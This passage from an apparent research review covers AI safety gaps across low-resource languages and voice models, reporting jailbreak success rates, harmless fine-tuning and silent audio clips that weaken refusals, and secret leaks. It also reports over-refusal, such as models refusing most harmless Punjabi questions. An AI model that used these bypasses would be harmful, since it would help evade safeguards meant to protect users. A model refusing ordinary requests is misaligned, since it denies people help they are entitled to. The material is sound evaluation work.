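Aziz and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier uses the model's activations to label each request harmful or harmless. They set its threshold for each language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. If a request is labelled harmful, the system adds the direction before the model answers. It also makes an adjustment for requests labelled harmless, to limit over-refusal.

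The table gives the percentage of requests refused. The last two columns cover the six least-supported languages and show the rate before and after the repair.

| Model | Harmful, ten best-supported languages | Harmful, six least-supported | Harmless, six least-supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 → 62.7 | 13.5 → 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 → 90.8 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 → 48.0 | 5.9 → 6.5 |
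| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 → 67.2 | 9.9 → 12.7 |

On average, the repair closed about half the gap in refusals of harmful requests. Gemma refused them almost as often as it did in the best-supported languages, while Llama still answered more than half of them.

Because most real requests are harmless, even the average rise in over-refusal of 2.8 percentage points would block many of them. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the repair would stop about 23 more harmful requests and about 2,800 more harmless ones in every 100,000. Over-refusal rose much more than average in some languages. Qwen's rate in Sinhala, for example, went from 11.6% to 25.6%. Even before the repair, the models refused harmless requests about nine times as often in the six languages as in the ten best-supported ones, where the rate was about 1%.

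Aziz and colleagues checked answer quality in four of the six languages with a translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Scores barely changed, but the models had scored only 23% to 35% before the repair. Guessing gives 25%, so the test could not have detected much loss of quality.

The repair also depends on examples in the target language. Without them, the repair made Llama worse, reducing the difference between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 points to 19.0. With the 64 examples, the difference rose to 41.5.

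A weak signal explains only some of the failures. After the repair, Qwen still answered some harmful requests. The classifier had flagged 67.8% of them as harmful, but the added direction had not produced a refusal. For Gemma the figure was 6.3%, so nearly all its remaining failures were classifier errors. A better threshold would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen.

Most of the test requests were machine translations, but the repair also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages. These prompts were written or edited by native speakers. The repair raised the refusal rate on them from 6% to 68% for Qwen, from 15% to 89% for Gemma and from 16% to 60% for Llama.

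### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested a larger Qwen2.5 model in three more languages. The model has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The languages were Belarusian, which is close to Russian, a well-supported language; Tajik, which is close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic; and Bashkir, a Turkic language with about a million native speakers.

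| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction | Separation of harmful from harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not applicable | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | not reported | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |

The last column is a silhouette score, which compares how close each request's activations are to its own group and to the other group. A score of 1 would mean two completely distinct groups, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

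In Belarusian, the groups were fairly distinct and adding the English direction restored nearly all refusals, which fits the account of Aziz and colleagues. In Bashkir and Tajik, the groups almost merged, and the model still answered over 40% of harmful requests with the direction added. This favours the older explanation that the model represents harm poorly in such languages. Directions that Ivanova computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests also had little reliable influence on refusals in any language.

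The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A silhouette score uses all the activations, whereas Aziz and colleagues measured position along a single direction, and groups that overlap overall can still differ consistently along one direction. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one several layers after the layer used in the test, and the Tajik direction several layers before it. The model may therefore hold some of the information in different layers for these languages.

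The partial recovery in Bashkir and Tajik is weak evidence about whether the model recognized the harm. Adding the direction supplies the signal from outside, so the recovery shows that the model can refuse in these languages, but not that it had noticed the harm. Ivanova reports the effect on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, so some of the recovery could be indiscriminate refusal.

This study tested one model, and Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the machine translations, with the least confidence in the Bashkir ones. WildGuard, a guard model, graded the answers. *AfriGuard* found that WildGuard often misses harmful requests in African languages, and it may also be less reliable in Bashkir than in English. Still, both studies most plausibly suggest that in languages such as Swahili, models often recognize harm but fail to act on it, while in languages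 with very little text they are also worse at recognizing it. All four models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the balance between these two causes could differ in the largest current models.

### Harmless requests that models already refuse

Any repair that adds refusals will affect people who may already get too many. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Punjabi and Odia. Native speakers translated 500 prompts into each language, including 125 harmless controls, such as a question about the capital of Kerala.

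Mistral 7B v0.2, a small open-weight model, refused 77 of 125 harmless prompts (61.6%) in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. These rates were among the highest, while Grok 3 and GPT-4o Mini had the lowest. Models also refused harmless prompts in languages with more text. Qwen1.5 7B refused 33.6% in Hindi, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu.

These refusals did not make Mistral safe. Over all prompts and languages, 45.5% of its responses were unsafe, and for Qwen1.5 the figure was 49.5%. Someone writing in Punjabi could therefore fail to get an answer to an ordinary question from a model that readily produced harmful text. (The grader's definition of "unsafe" included factual errors, so some of these responses may have been merely wrong.)

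GPT-4o graded the responses, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to good, at 0.64 (0.60 in Punjabi) on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give no English refusal rate beside their highest figures, so a parity gap can't be calculated from them.

### Refusal training in many languages

The most direct repair is to give a model examples of refusals in more languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) presents RefusEU, a dataset built for this purpose, with 2,889 training examples in each of 12 European languages. Each example contains a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer, and training teaches the model to prefer the refusal.

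The experiment started with versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer reliably refused, so that any improvement would come from the new training. Before that training, the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, gave harmful answers 67.9% of the time on average. Training in all 12 languages reduced this to 0.5%, and training in English alone reduced it to 5.1%. After English-only training, the rate remained particularly high in Slovenian (19.8%) and Slovak (13.5%), compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages.

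The 12-language run had 12 times as many examples as the English one, which could account for some of its advantage. But a run with half as many examples as the 12-language one, all in six well-supported languages, still produced harmful answers an average of 5.2% of the time in the other six, compared with 0.8% for the 12-language run. So including examples in those other six languages probably mattered too.

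Results for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version seemed to contradict this. In the six less-supported languages, 3.3% of its answers were harmful after English-only training, compared with 6.0% after 12-language training. But English-only training also made the model more likely to reply in the wrong language, which a safety score alone does not show. In German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40%. Krasnodębska and colleagues saw a related problem in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was the safest model they tested but almost always replied in English with the same one-sentence refusal.

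The researchers also measured answer quality with the translated MMLU, where scores fell by less than half a point on average, and with 50 ordinary tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. Correctness on these tasks generally declined, most of all in the less-supported languages. They did not report an over-refusal rate, although every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal. A model that had started to refuse everything would probably have done badly on the ordinary tasks, but a smaller rise in over-refusal could have gone unnoticed.

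RefusEU also leaves out the languages with the largest gaps. Its less-supported group includes Polish, which Aziz and colleagues put in their best-supported group. *How I Aligned Your Model* covers more languages, with training data in 44, and measures over-refusal directly. Its developers wrote templates with blanks for harmful or harmless terms, so each harmful request has a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording. The training includes refusals for the harmful requests and helpful answers for the harmless ones.

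The table shows percentages before and after the full training. The first two measures are averages over many languages. The third is OR-Bench, a test made up of harmless requests that look suspicious, and the fourth is a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal, matched requests | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 34.6 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
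| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 83.2 → 38.4 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 49.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 24.8 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests, so the two goals need not conflict. Olmo became much safer but refused seven times as many of the matched harmless requests. Llama hardly changed on those but did much worse on OR-Bench. (About a fifth of the OR-Bench requests are in fact harmful, according to the study's automated judge, so the ideal score is not zero.)

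All four models lost between 7 and 16 points in maths. The study suggests that the general instruction data mixed into the training may have been poor, in which case better data might avoid some of the loss. Safety improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training as in those included. That is encouraging for languages without prepared data, though it does not guarantee a gain in any particular one.

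### Adjusting about 3% of the parameters

Full retraining takes a lot of computing power, and many groups that work on less-supported languages have little. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) propose changing only about 3% of a model's parameters. The changes are made to attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text.

They first look for the heads that matter most in each language. They give the model simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with the example answers shuffled so that it tends to fail. Then they restore one head's normal activity at a time and measure how much this helps the model find the right answer. Once they have the most important heads, they compare the model's parameters with those of a version that gives harmful answers. They subtract a scaled part of the difference, but only in the selected heads:

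repaired model = original model − λ × (harmful version − original model, selected heads only)

The number λ sets the strength of the change. They tested the method on four open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters, in 12 languages from English to Tamil and Telugu. They report that it substantially reduced harmful answers in well-supported, moderately supported and less-supported languages.

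*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) measures safety as the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, which cannot detect over-refusal. It also reports that the method preserved general ability on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

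This omission matters for Soteria because the method alters heads selected for their importance to ordinary tasks in a language, not for their part in harmful answers. A Telugu speaker would want to know whether the repaired model still writes good Telugu and still answers questions about, say, storing pesticides safely.

### Small guard models for African languages

A developer can also put a better filter in front of the model instead of changing the model itself. *AfriGuard* trained guard models with 270 million parameters for Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. One labels requests safe or unsafe, and another assigns a category of harm. The study reports that they were competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, a general-purpose guard model from Google about 33 times their size. Even a service with little computing power can use a model this small to check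 every request.

However, ShieldGemma is a weak baseline in these languages. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, was 53.1%. Random guessing would score around 50%, because the test has about as many safe requests as unsafe ones. A chat model with 9 billion parameters and extra training in African languages scored 90.6%. Unlike ShieldGemma, the small guard models also had the advantage of training on data made in much the same way as the test.

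This test does count errors on harmless requests, since each scenario, such as a local political dispute, includes two safe and two unsafe prompts. Among existing guard models, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss unsafe prompts, while most of the others more often flagged safe ones. But a service cannot work out from an F1 score how many of its Hausa users would be denied a legitimate answer, because that depends on the false-alarm rate and on how few real requests are harmful.

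A filter also cannot improve the answers it lets through. *AfriGuard* rated several chat models' language quality from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 in English and 8.4 in the African languages, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, scored 99.0 and 86.2. As in the Yoruba results of Anyanwu and colleagues, weak models often seemed safe only because their replies were broken or incomplete. After training on proper responses, one such model, Tiny Aya Earth, gave fewer broken replies and refused clearly more often.

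*CREST* (2025) addresses the shortage of data by grouping 100 languages by similarity and training a guard model on translations into only 13 well-supported ones, relying on the training to carry over to related languages. This takes much less work than preparing data for every language, but the languages without training data need their own tests. Aziz and colleagues found that safety calibration in one less-supported language carried over well to others in Gemma but unevenly in Llama, with no clear pattern by language family or script.

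### Translated data and data from native speakers

Nearly all of these repairs used machine translation or model-generated text, which can introduce errors into the safety labels as well as the language. If a mistranslation makes a harmful example harmless, a guard model trained on the old label learns to block harmless text. *CultureGuard* (2025), which presents a multilingual guard model, describes such changes as more serious for training than ordinary translation errors. Its method translates each text back into English and checks whether an English guard model still gives it the same label. This catches some errors, but not the loss of a local meaning that disappears in English.

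Native speakers can write examples about local parties, insults or remedies that translation would never produce. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, prompts with local names bypassed refusals about as often as otherwise identical prompts with generic terms. But fewer than half of the harmful behaviours they elicited appeared with both versions. Training or testing on only one kind would therefore miss many failures.

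The best evidence that human data helps comes from work on cultural harm, such as dismissive descriptions of local customs. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee describe a project that asked annotators from different cultures to choose between several answers, then trained models on their preferences. The trained models gave substantially fewer culturally harmful answers and answered questions at least as well as before. The account does not include an over-refusal rate.

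None of these studies trained the same model on equal amounts of native-written and translated data, so the size of any advantage from native-written data is unknown. Collecting such data is slow even for a few languages, because native speakers have to be found, paid and protected from distressing material. As a compromise, *AfriGuard* generated prompts in English, translated them by machine and had native speakers correct and label them.

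Native speakers may be most useful for checking the harmless examples. When native or fluent speakers reviewed a sample from *How I Aligned Your Model* in 11 languages, they rated the prompts as natural and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they disagreed with a "harmless" label, it was often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful to them. Training on those labels could teach a model to answer some requests that speakers of the language would want it to refuse, and a test based on them would count some reasonable refusals as errors.

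## Speaking instead of typing: safety tests of voice models

Voice lets people use a chatbot without reading or typing. A blind person can speak and listen instead of using a screen, and voice may be the only option for someone who cannot read or whose disability makes typing difficult. People without a smartphone can call a voice service from an ordinary phone.

Studies differ on how much weaker safeguards are for spoken requests than for typed ones. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. But the models mostly failed to respond to risks revealed only by the speaker's voice or background sounds, such as when a child asks how to use a power drill. Three other studies found weaker safeguards in speech, at least for some models. Much of the disagreement seems to come from which models the researchers tested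 and what they counted as a failure.

### Two designs for a voice service

A developer can build a voice service from one program that transcribes speech, an ordinary language model that answers the text, and another program that reads the answer aloud. The alternative is a speech model, which takes in audio directly. A speech model usually combines an audio encoder, which turns the recording into lists of numbers, with a language model that can process those numbers alongside text.

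The choice affects which safeguards still work:

| Safeguard | Transcribe first | Speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Works as it does for typed text, if the transcript is accurate | May carry over only partly from text |
| Filter on requests | Checks the transcript | Needs a separate transcript or a filter that accepts audio |
| Filter on answers | Checks the text before a program reads it aloud | Works if the model also writes its answer as text |
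| Monitoring | Reviewers can read the transcripts | Reviewers need recordings or separate transcripts |
| Response to age, tone or background | Impossible unless another program detects them | Possible |

*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between transcribing speech and using a model that processes it directly. Transcription lets a service use well-tested text safeguards, but it introduces errors and discards accent, emotion and tone. A speech model keeps that information, but some commercial filters do not check audio, so a service built on a speech model may have no filter on requests unless its developer adds transcription back.

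A speech model also learns to refuse largely from text. Developers typically start with a language model that already refuses harmful typed requests, then train it to understand recordings. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) argue that these inherited refusals are fragile because developers have not reinforced them by training on harmful recordings.

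General ability does not fully carry over from text to speech either. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (*Understanding the Modality Gap*, 2025) built eight speech models from four open-weight text models and tested them on knowledge, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With spoken questions, the speech models scored about 25% lower on average than the original models did with typed ones. About a third of the loss came from the extra training, which also lowered scores on typed questions, and the rest came from the switch to speech. A speech model can therefore seem safe because it misunderstood a harmful request, as some text models did with requests in Base64 or Yoruba.

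### Harmful words, typed and spoken

Wang and colleagues released VoxSafeBench in April 2026 and have since revised it. It has 22 tasks and about 26,000 test items in English and Chinese. The team used it to test eight versions of speech models from Google, OpenAI and three Chinese developers. In one group of tasks, the risk is in the words themselves. Each request in this group comes in three forms: typed text, a clean recording, and a recording with a more varied voice and sometimes background sound.

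The table shows the percentage of harmful English requests that six of the models each refused. The requests made no attempt to get round the models' safeguards. A response counted as a refusal if the model declined or redirected the user without giving harmful details.

| Model | Typed | Clean recording | Varied recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
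| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | not tested | 97.0 | 97.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro failed to refuse 17.5% of typed requests but only 7.9% of those in clean recordings, a parity gap of almost 10 percentage points in favour of speech. The largest drop in refusal rate from text to speech in either language was 4.4 points, for Gemini 3 Flash with varied Chinese recordings.

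Jailbreaks weakened refusals in both channels, often more in text. When Wang and colleagues used single-message jailbreaks in English, Gemini 3 Flash refused 17.4% of typed requests and 47.7% of spoken ones. They suggest that models give more weight to helpfulness in text and write longer, more detailed answers, but more often give a short refusal in speech. Kimi-Audio instead refused more typed jailbreaks (78.0%) than spoken ones (63.3%).

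Wang and colleagues describe secrets such as account numbers and passwords as the clear exception to this fairly even protection. In these tasks, a user gives the model a secret and asks it to repeat, format, check or save it, and the model fails if it restates the secret. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 23.9% of typed requests and 77.7% of clean recordings. Gemini 3 Flash also did much worse in speech. But all five versions of the open-weight models did slightly better in speech than in text, so the weakness seems to be more specific to Google's models than to speech in general.

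The expected answer in VoxSafeBench is also debatable. A blind person who dictates an account number may need the assistant to read it back, because that is the easiest way to check that it heard every digit. VoxSafeBench would score reading the number back as a leak. A developer who trained a model to pass the test would need to make sure people could still confirm what they had said.

### Risks that only the voice reveals

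In the other group of tasks, the words are harmless and the risk comes from who is speaking, how they sound or what is happening around them. For example, a child asks about a power drill, someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home, or a user raises a sensitive medical matter while other people talk nearby. Wang and colleagues checked that each request would be acceptable from an adult in a quiet room. They also reminded the models to consider the voice and background before answering.

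Most models did badly. GPT-4o-Audio directly answered every request spoken in a child's voice. In 39.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the child and then either added a warning or declined. When text models received the same words with a written note that the speaker was a child, the best one responded acceptably 92.5% of the time.

To find out why, the researchers asked the speech models about the recordings, such as whether a voice belonged to a child or an adult. They also repeated the original requests with the cue written out. Each cell below gives percentages for Gemini 3 Pro, followed by those for the version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before it answers.

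| Cue | Identified it when asked | Acted on it in audio | Acted on it when written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1 / 92.0 | 39.5 / 18.5 | 85.0 / 58.0 |
| Child in the background | 84.5 / 96.0 | 42.5 / 49.3 | 75.0 / 68.0 |
| Slurred speech | 92.5 / 81.6 | 76.1 / 25.9 | 92.0 / 62.5 |
| Angry voice | 64.3 / 48.0 | 16.3 / 1.3 | 32.0 / 22.0 |
| Other people talking nearby | 91.5 / 77.0 | 94.3 / 50.3 | 100.0 / 72.0 |

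Both models could usually identify a child's voice but often ignored it when answering. Aziz and colleagues similarly found that text models may represent a request in a less-supported language as harmful without refusing it. The two voice models often missed anger, and even a written note about it rarely led them to calm the speaker down before discussing a sharp knife. Two weaker models, Kimi-Audio and the standard version of Mimo-Audio, each recognised a child's voice only about 1% of the time.

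These scores may understate how often the models answered safely. A careful answer earned no credit unless it mentioned the cue, and people may disagree about how much help a child should get with a light bulb or a drill. But the test also made the task easier by reminding the models to listen to the voice and background, a reminder that many real conversations would lack.

Synthetic speech does not seem to explain the failures. When three adults recorded the scripts for four of the safety and privacy cues, including anger and a child in the background, average scores changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. However, Wang and colleagues did not repeat the tests of child speakers or slurred speech with real recordings.

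A service that transcribes speech before the language model receives it would miss these cues, because the child's request and the adult's produce the same transcript. Its developer could add a program that detects a child's voice and writes a note for the language model. The gains from written cues suggest that this could work well, but every detection error would affect the answer. For example, an adult with a high voice might be mistaken for a child and refused instructions for a drill.

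Privacy failures can affect people who have to hear their answers aloud. When other people were audible in the background, GPT-4o-Audio answered 91.5% of sensitive requests directly. Gemini 3 Pro responded to the lack of privacy in 94.3% of cases, usually by giving a warning and then the answer. Another task, which used recordings of 18 real speakers, tested what happens when one person shares a secret and an impostor later asks for it, as could happen on a shared household phone. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model on this task, but in English it still revealed the secret about 36% of the time.

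### Why other studies found weaker refusals

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, tested whether a speaker's emotion changes a model's response. They synthesized 520 harmful requests as speech in a neutral voice and in five emotions, each at three intensities. In March 2026, Aloufi and colleagues compared typed and spoken harmful requests. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RedVox, a benchmark of real voices in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

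| Study | Models | Voices in the main safety tests | Speech compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Eight versions, including Gemini 3 and GPT-4o-Audio | Synthetic, varied | Similar refusal rates |
| Feng and colleagues | Ten, including Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Flash | Synthetic, with six kinds of emotional delivery | More unsafe answers in six models, fewer in four |
| Aloufi and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal | One synthetic, neutral voice | Less safe in both models |
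| Savoldi and colleagues | Eight, including Gemini 3.1 and GPT-realtime-2 | 26 real speakers | Less safe in most open-weight models |

The results depend heavily on how failure is measured. Feng and colleagues counted replies without a typical refusal phrase, and separately had GPT-4o judge whether the content was harmful. Nine of the ten models did worse in speech than in text by the first measure, but only six did by the second. For the open-weight model SALMONN 7B, the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 19.8% in text to 87.0% in speech, while the share judged harmful rose only from 23.7% to 28.1%, so most of the extra non-refusals were not harmful. Some may have been confused replies to speech the model had not understood.

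The biggest increases in unsafe answers came from older open-weight models that were already unsafe in text. SALMONN 13B's rate, for instance, rose from 48.5% to 73.6%. The rate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 1.4% to 3.4%, whereas both Gemini 3 models in VoxSafeBench refused spoken requests more often than typed ones in English. Google may have improved its safety training for audio, but the different requests used in the two studies could also explain the change.

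Models that appear in more than one study help separate these explanations. Qwen3-Omni refused typed and spoken requests about equally in VoxSafeBench, and it was the only open-weight model in RedVox that did not follow the general pattern of weaker protection with audio. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from differences between models.

The choice of requests may also explain why studies of Qwen2-Audio disagree. Feng and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of blunt harmful instructions, and found slightly fewer unsafe answers in speech (1.8%) than in text (2.3%). Aloufi and colleagues found the model less safe in speech with a broader set of requests that included discrimination and controversial topics. In RedVox, nearly a third of the requests concerned stereotypes, and the comparison of speech with text counted unsafe answers together with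 "controversial" ones, whose harm depends on the context. A model may recognise a plain request for a crime in any channel but handle borderline material less consistently.

Aloufi and colleagues report a loss of safety from text to audio of about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal. These figures are hard to compare with the rest because they are relative. If unsafe answers rose from 10% to 13.1%, for example, the relative increase would be 31% but the parity gap only 3.1 points. The paper does not give the text results needed to calculate the actual gap. One of its authors also checked a sample of the automated judge's safety labels and agreed with only 68% of them.

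In Savoldi and colleagues' speech tests, a person spoke the harmful statement and then typed a short follow-up, such as a request for advice. The text version put everything into one typed request, often worded differently. Some of the difference between the speech and text results could therefore come from the wording or from splitting the request. RedVox has no test in which the whole request is spoken, although a phone caller would speak all of it.

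Another RedVox test avoids this problem by adding a recording of silence or background noise to a typed request and leaving the words unchanged. For Voxtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, this raised the share of unsafe or controversial answers by up to 20 percentage points. Because the recording added no information, the presence of audio itself seems to have weakened the model's text safeguards.

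Models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the other four languages, even though all five languages have plenty of training data. These figures cover both spoken requests and typed requests with a recording attached. Voxtral's rate was 14% in English and 28% in both French and Spanish. Someone who speaks a less-supported language to a voice assistant might face weaker safeguards for both speech and language, but RedVox cannot show how large the combined effect would be.

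The speaker's emotion had no consistent effect across models. In tests by Feng and colleagues, MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave unsafe answers most often when the speaker sounded angry, Gemini 2.0 Flash when the speaker sounded disgusted, and Qwen2-Audio when the speaker sounded sad. Feng and colleagues conclude that a medium level of emotion is often the riskiest, but this held for only five of the ten models. In MiniCPM-o 2.6, the unsafe rate was 3.7% with moderate anger and 16.9% with strong anger. A developer would therefore have to test each model with a range of voices, especially for a service whose callers may be upset.

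### What OpenAI and Google report

Developers could settle some of these questions by publishing matched results for their own voice products. Savoldi and colleagues looked for safety results in the model cards, technical reports and papers of 38 speech models. The documents for only 11 models described safety tests and named the languages involved, and those for three others described tests without naming a language. Only three of the 38 models had documents that listed both typed and spoken requests as test inputs, the minimum needed to calculate a parity gap.

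The survey found no such comparison for the current voice models from OpenAI or Google. It lists safety tests of Gemini 3 with text and images but not speech. For GPT-realtime-2, it records that OpenAI applied safety measures but lists no tests. The researchers covered only the latest version in each model family and searched for a fixed set of words such as "safety" and "jailbreak", so they could have missed results that a company published elsewhere or for an earlier model.

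RedVox provides some outside evidence about these products. GPT-realtime-2 gave unsafe answers to about 1% of requests, the lowest rate of the eight models. But another 9.9% of its responses were "safe by accident", meaning harmless because the model had misunderstood the request. The two Gemini 3.1 models gave unsafe answers to about 2% and 3% of requests and rarely misunderstood them. However, a larger share of their answers were controversial, about 9% and 13%, compared with 3% for GPT-realtime-2.

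GPT-realtime-2 was the safest model in the test, partly because it misunderstood some harmful requests. If it misunderstands harmless requests at a similar rate, about one caller in ten would get an irrelevant answer. RedVox contains no harmless requests, so it doesn't test this.

### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Organisations often adapt an existing model by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. A health charity, for example, might fine-tune an open-weight speech model on recordings of ordinary questions so that it understands local callers better. Roh and colleagues found that such training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when every recording is harmless.

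The researchers trained three open-weight speech models on spoken questions and answers, then tested them with 520 harmful requests read aloud by a speech synthesiser. The table gives the percentage of those requests that got a harmful answer. For the last three columns, they trained each model on a randomly chosen part of their main dataset.

| Model | Before | After 25% of the data | After 50% | After 75% |
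|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 32.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 |

Harmful answers increased in eight of the nine cases. In a worst-case test, the researchers chose harmless training examples that their software rated as most similar to harmful requests, and Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers reached 87.1%. An organisation with an ordinary collection of recordings should expect rates closer to those in the table.

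A test with typed requests might not reveal the damage from fine-tuning. The effects of fine-tuning on audio and on text also differ between models. When Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 on one selection of recordings, the rate of harmful answers to spoken requests rose to 20.2%. When they used transcripts of the same recordings instead, the rate was 2.1%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on text (16.4%) than after training on audio (9.4%).

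The researchers think that the models still detect harmful requests after fine-tuning but no longer refuse them. The audio encoder stayed unchanged during training, while a signal associated with refusal weakened in the later layers of the language model. The measurement is shaky for Qwen2.5-Omni because the researchers found the signal by comparing requests that the original model had refused with requests that it had answered, and it had answered only one of the 520.

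Better evidence comes from a simple fix that Roh and colleagues tested, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. It cut the rate of harmful answers to the 520 requests to nearly zero in the most damaged versions of the models, which had evidently kept the ability to refuse. However, that rate doesn't show whether the instruction also made the models refuse harmless requests.

Choosing training examples unlike harmful requests also helped, but not reliably. It made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than before fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-Omni still became less safe in most cases.

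### Accents, speech impairments and transcription errors

A transcription error can cause a filter to block a harmless question, for example if a caller says "gum" and the program transcribes it as "gun". It can also cause the filter to miss a harmful request if the program garbles the important word. If the service passes only the transcript to the language model, the model receives the same garbled text and may not be able to help with the request. The risk is greater when a speech model works from the audio and a filter checks a separate transcript, because the model might correctly interpret a request that the filter has missed.

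Transcription errors are more common for some speakers. Wang and colleagues checked their synthetic recordings with Whisper, a widely used transcription model from OpenAI, and discarded any in which it got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the recordings with African English accents and 6.8% of those with Indian English accents, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for varieties of Chinese. The comparison mixes two languages, so accent may not explain the whole difference.

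The same check limits what VoxSafeBench can show about accents, because it removes the voices that a transcription program gets wrong most often. People with those voices are the most likely to have trouble with a real service. Xiang and colleagues applied a similar filter, with a 10% limit, to the synthetic speech they used for training. If developers do this widely, both training and tests will underrepresent speech that is hard to transcribe.

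Among the remaining recordings, varied voices had little effect on refusals. In English, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 0.7 percentage points between the clean and varied recordings. But the varied set mixes accents, ages, emotions and background sounds, so a problem with one accent could disappear in the average.

Aloufi and colleagues compared accents separately, using the same harmful requests for each. Phi-4-Multimodal's responses differed most in severity between African accents and English or American ones. Qwen2-Audio's differed most between Indian accents and American or Australian ones. The study's measure shows that the models treated the groups differently, but not whether speakers with African or Indian accents got more harmful answers or more refusals.

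Tests with real voices were more reassuring about missed harms. Savoldi and colleagues compared native and non-native speakers of English and found a negligible or statistically insignificant difference in five of the eight models. The largest difference was in GPT-realtime-2, which gave non-native speakers more irrelevant but harmless replies. The comparison involved only 18 speakers, all researchers who spoke English well, so it may underestimate the difficulty other callers would have.

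An accent can also affect how a model judges the speaker. In VoxSafeBench, two voices said the same words and the model was asked which speaker was more likely to have committed a crime. Gemini 3 Flash chose the speaker with the non-native accent more often than the one with the native accent, by 15 percentage points when the question was in English and by 63 when it was in Chinese. The question offered no neutral option, which probably exaggerated the bias, although a model could still decline to choose.

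There is much less evidence about speech impairments. None of these safety tests reports results for people who stammer or whose speech is slurred because of a stroke, cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease, so the tests cannot show whether these speakers get more harmful answers, more refusals or more irrelevant replies. The four comparisons of speech with text also don't report how often models refuse harmless spoken requests from any speaker. The nearest figure is from a VoxSafeBench check in which models wrongly objected to about 9% of recordings with harmless background sounds.

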